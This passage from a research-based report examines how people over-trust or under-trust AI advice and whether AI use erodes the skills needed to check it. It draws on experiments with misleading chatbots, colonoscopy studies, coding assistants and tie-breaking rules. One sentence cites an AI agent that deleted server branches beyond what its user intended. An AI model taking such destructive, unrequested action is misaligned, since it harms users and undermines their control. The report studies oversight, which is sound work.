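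Wrong answers also tend to look like right ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models present invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones, and that users mistake this polish for reliability. A human adviser who doesn't know the answer may hesitate or explain it badly, which warns the listener.

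People also put in less effort once they see a suggestion, particularly a confident one, as happened in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

Finally, people often ask an AI about things they can't judge for themselves. Someone who asks what a contract clause means because they can't understand it is unlikely to notice if the explanation is wrong.

### Reasonable trust and automation bias

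People can reason correctly and still accept a wrong answer. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the AI will be right in 79% of those disagreements. Without any other evidence, the person should side with the AI every time. They will then be right 90% of the time, but they will accept all of the AI's errors.

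In automation bias, by contrast, a person adopts the machine's suggestion instead of searching and judging for themselves, and so misses evidence they could have used. This can lead to errors of commission, such as prescribing a wrong dose because the software suggested it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a wrong dose because the software raised no alarm. Guardrails can also lead to errors of omission, since people who rely on an automated check may stop looking for what it misses.

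Some people who accept wrong AI answers have reasonable trust in the AI, and they need better information about when it fails. Others have the evidence but don't use it, and need a reason to look at it.

One sign of reasonable trust is that people rely on an AI less as its record gets worse. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that made one, three or five errors in ten attempts to draw diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which earned them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

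People therefore lowered their bids, but by only 6 cents, while the expected reward, based on the record they had seen, fell from 45 cents to 25. All the bids were also below the expected reward. This suggests that people relied on the tool too little, although they had to write its instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

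### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an AI's track record affects people who talk with it. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

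In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. It argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. After each conversation, some participants learned the correct answer (outcome feedback) and others did not.

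The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, person unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, person unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, person confident and correct | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, person confident and correct | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

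Without feedback, people followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times in a row.

In the last conversation of the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, against a correct one that participants held with 95% confidence on average, so every figure in the last two rows is an error rate. An adviser that had always been wrong talked 48% of people without feedback out of a correct answer, and 21% of those with feedback.

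Feedback seems to have had the opposite effect when the adviser had a good record. With feedback, 67% of people gave up a correct answer to follow an adviser that had been right until then, compared with 38% without it. Following such an adviser is usually sensible, but people who know an AI is very accurate may therefore be the least likely to catch its rare mistakes.

The 61% in the first experiment is harder to justify as reasonable trust. When a question has only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the answer must be the other option. Anyone who judged this adviser by its record should have done the opposite of what it advised. Most participants followed it even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

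The experiments also support the idea that fluent argument is persuasive in itself. In the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 42% of participants who had a conversation and 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating the answer. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the last conversation, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. Arguing for a wrong answer seems to have reduced human advisers' persuasiveness more than GPT-5's, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

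Confident people were somewhat harder to mislead. Among people whose first answer was correct, Jones and colleagues estimate that AI advisers misled 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. But confidence is a poor guide to when to reject an AI's advice, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to mislead, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder.

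These rates may be higher than in ordinary work, where most AI errors are unintended. The researchers instructed the adviser to persuade people of wrong answers and did not pay participants for accuracy.

### When the truth arrives late or never

Programmers sometimes get the kind of feedback that helped in these experiments, because a failed test can reveal an error within minutes. In many other jobs, people find out late or never whether the AI was right. A recruiter who follows an AI's advice to reject an applicant never finds out how that person would have done. Court staff may never hear about a default judgment they should have refused, because the defendant had not responded to the lawsuit. Even when people do learn the result, it may have several causes. A business plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI's advice.

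People in these jobs can't count on experience to correct how much they trust AI. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people adopted GPT-5's answer the first time it disagreed with them, compared with 50% when the adviser was human. People started with high trust in the AI and needed evidence of its failures to lower it.

In the third experiment, people who got no feedback changed their minds in 81% of early disagreements when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong, so they had some sense of which arguments were bad. But they did not follow the always-wrong adviser any less in the last conversation. They seem to have rejected individual answers without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

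If reviewers get no feedback from their work, their organisation could thoroughly check a random sample of cases and tell them the results. This works best when the AI is wrong fairly often. If it is right 99% of the time, a sample of 100 cases will contain only about one error to learn from. The organisation could add cases with planted errors, though these may not resemble the real ones.

### Cognitive surrender

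In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which someone hands over a specific task, such as a sum, but keeps thinking about the problem.

The researchers gave participants seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

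In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the harm, because many of these people would have chosen the tempting answer without any help. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, which is a better measure of its effect. Access to the chatbot helped overall, since people with it would have been right about 51% of the time if right and wrong advice had been equally common, 5 points more than people without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI can be the best choice.

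The results also can't show whether people stopped thinking or considered the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. But people with the chatbot were overconfident. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. The gain in accuracy was much smaller.

Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Reading the chatbot's reply uses up some of the 30 seconds, so the result may not apply to longer tasks.

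In the third experiment, half of the 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and they found out immediately whether they were right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected right advice | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
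| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who received payment and feedback rejected wrong advice more often and right advice less often. Their d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the others. The short lesson in Estonia, by contrast, mainly made students more suspicious.

Without the chatbot, the group that received payment and feedback was also 22 points more accurate than the others, which suggests that the others could have done better if they had tried harder. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, because everyone in that group received both. Even they accepted 58% of the wrong advice, and when the chatbot was wrong, they did 19 points worse than they did without it.

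### Requiring a first answer

Few employers can pay staff for each correct answer or tell them immediately whether they were right, but employers can change the software. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw recommends that people who want to protect their own judgement form an answer before consulting the AI. This should keep their view independent of the AI's and show where the two disagree.

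People who answer a question before talking to an adviser may still abandon a correct answer. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered first, and many changed their minds after talking to the adviser.

The same was true in Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), a series of experiments in which doctors made diagnoses and members of the public answered science questions. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and its confidence level, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The medical AI was simulated and was right about 71% of the time.

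In one experiment, doctors had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the AI was wrong and they had disagreed with it, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time otherwise. When the AI was right and they had disagreed, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. Requiring a first answer therefore didn't eliminate overreliance or underreliance. Because every doctor had to give one, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

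### Explanations and delays fitted to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what people saw according to their latest trust rating. If it was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. If it was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested this with the simulated AI and then with a real but small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. The results for the real model, which advised people on science questions, were:

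| | Standard advice | Explanations fitted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each column is based on only 30 people, but results also improved in the same direction in the experiments with the simulated AI, for both doctors and the public. Few other measures have reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

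Showing explanations on every problem helped less than showing them only at certain times, and sometimes did harm. Doctors who always saw reasons for the AI's answer became less accurate than those who saw none.

When people's trust in the AI was high, making them wait 10 seconds after seeing its advice on science questions also reduced overreliance and improved their accuracy. Showing a message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking made little difference when trust was low.

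These methods are hard to use at work mainly because they require measuring how much the user trusts the AI. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few employees would do for long. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour and the AI's record instead, their best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the reported ratings. Participants also gave their ratings after learning the correct answer. Without that feedback, people's trust may have little to do with how good the AI is.

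### Making assumptions visible

An AI agent often presents a plan before it acts, and a plan rests on assumptions the user may not share. The agent that deleted branches from the server, for example, assumed its user wanted more than the local branches deleted. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompting people to look for such assumptions helps them notice a faulty plan.

In one experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to select a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

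People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered what might go wrong, but not significantly less often than those given no prompt. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work. The results for overall accuracy conflict. People who looked for assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of judging the work correctly were 55% lower than with no prompt. The experiment doesn't establish that prompting people to look for assumptions is better than giving them no prompt.

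Users seem to be poor judges of what helps them. They rated the question about what might go wrong as the more helpful one, but people who answered it accepted the most faulty work.

### Fatigue

None of these experiments shows that the gains last through a working day. Participants had five short conversations in Jones and colleagues' study, solved seven puzzles in Shaw and Nave's, and worked through 30 problems in Srinivasan and Thomason's. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in mental workload between their prompts, but their sessions lasted only about an hour.

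These gains may fade. Explanations that appeared on every problem worked less well than occasional ones, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Pauses also add time: 10 seconds before each of 1,000 approvals would add nearly three hours. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. Frustrated users may switch such measures off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

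Interrupting people rarely would probably work better than interrupting them at every answer. An automated check could pause the user only when it finds something suspicious. A larger share of the answers people stopped to examine would then be wrong, so checking them would feel less like a waste of time. Users would still get no warning about errors the check missed.

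## Whether working with AI erodes the skill to check it

Pausing a user when an answer looks suspicious helps only if the user can work out what is wrong with it. That takes knowledge of the subject, which people usually keep up by doing the work themselves. If an AI does the work instead, the people who check it may gradually lose that knowledge. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying on AI too much.

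In the remaining-error formula, the worry is that the catch rate, d, depends on unaided skill and falls as practice declines. Take the checker from the earlier examples, who catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects 2% of right answers. Suppose this person's catch rate falls by about a fifth, to 39.5%, while the false alarm rate stays the same:

| AI accuracy | Errors per 1,000 with no check | Errors left at a 50% catch rate | Errors left at a 39.5% catch rate |
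|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 116 | 137 |
| 90% | 100 | 68 | 78.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 44 | 49 |

With the 80%-accurate AI, the loss of skill cuts the checker's benefit by a quarter. With the 95%-accurate AI, it removes nearly all of the benefit, which falls from a net 6 errors removed per 1,000 to fewer than one. Reviewers of a better AI therefore need to keep more of their skill to be useful, although they probably also get less practice.

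Few researchers have measured how often people catch AI errors before and after a period of AI use. Most measure how well people do the task without AI, which is a related but different skill. A programmer might forget how to write a piece of code and still spot a bug in it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their skill is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It ran only on some days, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than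 2,000 colonoscopies.

In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative fall of about a fifth, which is the figure used in the table above. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

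But other things changed besides the software. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. The new patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find.

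The results with the AI switched on give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. The same device had raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier trial. The same gain here would have produced a rate of about 34% if the patients had been similar and the doctors equally careful. Either the doctors searched less carefully even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

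The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six earlier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But large growths are easier to see, as Shazia Siddique notes in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, so a slightly less careful doctor may miss small ones first. Siddique also warns that the best performers slipped most. Detection fell furthest at the centres where it had been highest, but Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, where unusually high results move back towards the average by chance.

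Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A patient with a missed growth is just as badly off either way, but a habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better at doing so without it, and weaker doctors showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI and that the study left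 out beginners. Neither colonoscopy study followed a similar group of doctors who never used AI, so neither can separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Randomised experiments avoid that problem, though they cover minutes instead of months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 1,222 participants in total. Some participants worked through a set of fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which gave the solution if they typed "answer?". Others did the same questions alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions, which they could answer or skip.

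| Experiment | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 307 people analysed | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants who had the AI could reach three by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank from 16 points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems in that experiment could be due to chance.

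People who had used the AI skipped more questions, but even if they would have solved every extra question they skipped, this would explain only about half of the gap in scores in each experiment. They also gave more wrong answers. One likely reason is that the other group had just practised on the earlier questions, while many AI users had copied the answers. If so, the AI users missed a chance to improve but didn't lose anything they already knew.

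The experiments also provide little evidence of how long the effect lasts, because participants were tested immediately after the AI was removed. They earned the same whatever they answered, so they had little reason to persist. A reviewer responsible for the result might try harder.

### A month of judging news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone.

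The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Participants caught fewer fakes without raising fewer false alarms on real items, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

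The 15-point decline is between tests that people took just after talking to the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as relative to "before the study started". Each session also began with an unaided test, and accuracy on that fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. People seem to have recovered between sessions. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the chatbot or tiredness explains part of the larger decline. They had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with the study could also have contributed.

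About a quarter of the participants (18 of 67) doubted the chatbot at first but came to feel that it was teaching them to spot fakes. The published decline is an average across all participants, so it doesn't prove that these 18 got worse, but the group showed no sign of the improvement the 18 described. The French pupils' questionnaires were also a poor guide.

The study also can't show whether people got worse at catching a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers had removed the six items the AI misjudged, so participants had little chance to practise disagreeing with it.

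### When AI improves unaided diagnosis

AI can also leave people better at working alone. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, ran two randomised experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with 336 and 240 medical students who had never learned to read scans. The students attended a one-hour lecture and a short workshop, then judged whether growths in 30 lung scans were cancerous. The AI highlighted each growth and estimated the probability of cancer. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established which growths were cancerous.

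The table shows how accurate students were when they worked without AI. For the second experiment, it covers only the last 15 scans, which all the students judged alone.

| Earlier use of AI | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 78% |
| In the workshop | 71% | 82% |
| On the first 15 scans | Not tested | 88% |

Students who had AI for the first 15 scans were 10 points more accurate on the remaining scans than students who had never had it. They missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Having AI in the workshop helped less. In the first experiment, students who had it there raised fewer false alarms but seemed to miss slightly more cancers.

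The first experiment also measured how well students checked the AI's answers, by comparing two groups who had AI during the test. Students who had also seen the AI in the workshop rejected 65% of its wrong diagnoses and 16% of its right ones, compared with 67% and 23% for students who had not. Seeing the AI in the workshop therefore made students less likely to overrule it when it was right, with no detectable drop in the share of wrong diagnoses they caught. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right diagnoses from wrong ones, was about 1.4, compared with about 1.2 for the other group. However, they were right 81% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone (83%).

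These students were beginners who had seen very few scans, so they could learn from ones with mostly correct labels. A doctor with 28 years' experience has less to learn from them. The experiments were also short, so they don't show whether the gain would last.

Doctors may benefit from early training with AI too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later found adenomas in 5.3 percentage points more patients than doctors who had learned without it. They also spent nearly a minute longer looking. But the study included only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

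### Asking for answers or explanations

Lung-scan software leaves the person to examine the scan and decide, while a chatbot can do the whole task. He and colleagues think the mental effort of examining and deciding is probably necessary for learning. An experiment with programmers gives some idea of what happens when people can choose how much effort to make.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the skills a person needs to check an AI's code: finding faults in code, explaining what code does and understanding the library's main ideas.

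Engineers with the assistant scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The assistant did not make people significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the number of people in each group:

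| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
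| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as engineers without AI. The 12 in the other groups averaged about 33%. The fastest group finished only a few minutes sooner than people who learned much more. People who had the AI fix their errors did worst and took the longest.

Nobody assigned the engineers to these groups, so more capable or curious people may simply have asked better questions. Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment offers similar evidence with the same weakness. People who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done equally well on an earlier test, but it had only three easy questions.

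A school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues provides stronger evidence, because the researchers chose which kind of help students received. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 mathematics students practised with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem, or without AI. Compared with students who practised without AI, the chatbot group scored 48% higher in practice and the tutor group 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did no worse.

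Whether AI harms learning depends a good deal on whether the person still has to reason about the problem. There is much better evidence on people learning something new than on experts, and most of it covers short periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while the huge records of how people use AI at work don't show what they are learning.

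### Keeping people in practice

One remedy is to have people do some of the work without AI, as Siddique recommends for colonoscopy. The Polish doctors already did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, so if AI did cause the decline, that much unaided work failed to prevent it. Okumura and colleagues found no decline at a centre where half of the rooms had no AI. Neither study varied the amount of unaided work, so they can't show how much is enough.

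Working without AI can also harm the people who depend on the work. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure is right, a hospital that switched the AI off one day in five would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients per 1,000. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded cases, where they could also find out immediately whether they were right.

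Organisations also need to test people without AI, because good results with it can hide a lack of skill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Among those who asked, results from the assisted period overestimated how well they would do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI tended to do worse without it.

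Everyday results usually vary too much to reveal one person's decline. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in a doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations by that doctor before the fall and another 820 after it. A test using recordings that all contain a growth would need only about 110 recordings each time to detect a proportionally equal fall in the doctor's catch rate, from 80% to 63%.

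Tests without AI may also encourage people to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nothing prevents people from using AI. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those linked to two elite contests that forbid AI. People who have to pass an unaided test may use AI to practise better instead of practising less, or the contests may select people who already worked that way.

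Software can also leave more of the thinking to its users. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that encouraged people to reflect on how they used an AI made them less likely to ask it for complete answers. But according to the paper, assistants that withhold answers have so far only prevented losses of skill, and have not made people better than those who never had AI.

Help that teaches people may also make them slower or less accurate while they use it. In the news study, guiding questions from the chatbot were associated with better detection of fakes afterwards, but slightly worse detection during the conversation. Rani and colleagues compared many conversational strategies, so the pattern could be partly chance. But Danry also describes the choice between asking and telling as "a trade-off between speed and effort". An employer could set aside time for staff to practise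 with an AI that asks questions, and let them use a faster one that gives answers when a patient or customer is waiting.

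## What to do when the person and the AI disagree

A person's skill changes the result only when they and the AI disagree. If both give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the team gives that answer, right or wrong. If their answers differ, exactly one is right, so the team's accuracy depends on which one it chooses.

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of questions and both are wrong on 2%. They disagree on the other 26%, and the AI is right in about 69% of those disagreements. A team would score 98% if it settled every disagreement correctly and 72% if it settled them all wrongly.

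An organisation can choose between at least four rules. The most common is that the person sees the AI's advice and then decides. A second is to use the AI's answer, either always or only when the AI is confident. A third is that the person and the AI judge independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. A fourth is that the AI summarises both views for the person to consider before deciding.

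### The tie-breaking rule

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives the tie-breaking rule its name and works out how accurate it is. One person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case. At least one person therefore backs every decision, which helps where the law requires human approval.

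If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, then

accuracy = p × a + p × [p × (1 − a) + a × (1 − p)]

The first term is the share of questions that the first person and the AI both get right. The expression in square brackets is the share on which they disagree, and p is the share of those disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy is 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.26, or 92.8%.

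| AI accuracy | Questions in dispute | Person always prevails | AI always prevails | Second person breaks ties | Every dispute settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 80% | 60% | 83.2% | 92% |
| 90% | 26% | 80% | 90% | 92.8% | 98% |
| 95% | 23% | 80% | 95% | 94.4% | 99% |

Radpour's 92% in the first row assumes that somebody always picks the right side. With a second person who is no better than the first, the team reaches only 83.2%.

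In the last row, the rule does slightly worse than the AI alone. Under this rule, the AI loses only when two people independently give the same answer against it. Two people who are each right 80% of the time are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94.1% of the time. An AI more accurate than that should prevail even against both of them. In general, tie-breaking beats the AI alone only if

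a < p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The limit is 84.5% for people who are right 70% of the time and 98.8% for people who are right 90% of the time. Training that makes people better at the task itself therefore lets them improve on a much more accurate AI.

The rule also takes fewer human judgements than asking several people. If people are 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, the rule takes about 126 human judgements for 100 questions. A majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree, takes about 232 and is right 89.6% of the time.

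These results assume that errors are independent, but two people with similar training often make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 30% of cases the second person gives the same answer as the first, right or wrong, and otherwise judges independently. The 92.8% then falls to 89.0%, which is below the AI's 90%.

### Tests on real judgements

Berger and colleagues applied the tie-breaking rule to six existing sets of judgements by people and machines. Two were about skin cancer, two about world events, one about deepfake videos, and one about whether offenders would be arrested again. In all six, tie-breaking was more accurate than a three-person majority vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majority votes of 15 people.

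But in all six, the rule was less accurate than the machine alone. People's errors overlapped with one another's and with the machine's, so there were too few mistakes that a second person could correct. Adding the rule would have reduced accuracy for an organisation free to use the AI without people, but improved it for one that must involve them.

A companion paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared tie-breaking with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. Its ten datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on subjects such as skin cancer, growths in the bowel, fake hotel reviews and news headlines. Tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain came from extra labour.

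Explaining the AI's advice usually did not close the gap. Four of the data sets also included people who saw explanations, in 16 versions. Tie-breaking was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so the second person was close to guessing and couldn't reliably settle a disagreement.

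The choice of tie-breaker matters a great deal. In five of the data sets, the researchers sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. For people in the weakest third, tie-breaking beat AI advice by 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but did about one point worse when the tie-breaker was also weak. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and send only the disputed ones to its best diagnosticians. If it could afford to train only a few people thoroughly, tie-breaking would be a good job for them.

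In both papers, the researchers tested the rule by combining answers that people had already given alone, so nobody worked under it. A real tie-breaker might judge differently because they would know that each case was in dispute, unless the organisation mixed in some undisputed ones.

### Telling right advice from wrong

*Beyond AI advice* also identifies where the usual arrangement goes wrong. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the first person and the AI disagreed.

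| | AI right, person wrong (21% of cases) | AI wrong, person right (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

When people disagreed with the AI, they mostly kept their own answers. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two thirds of its correct advice. Overall, they settled only about 52% of disagreements correctly, hardly better than chance.

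Tie-breakers settled about 62% of disagreements correctly. The AI was right in about the same share, so always accepting its answer would have worked equally well. Tie-breakers did poorly when the AI was wrong because the cases an AI gets wrong often mislead people too.

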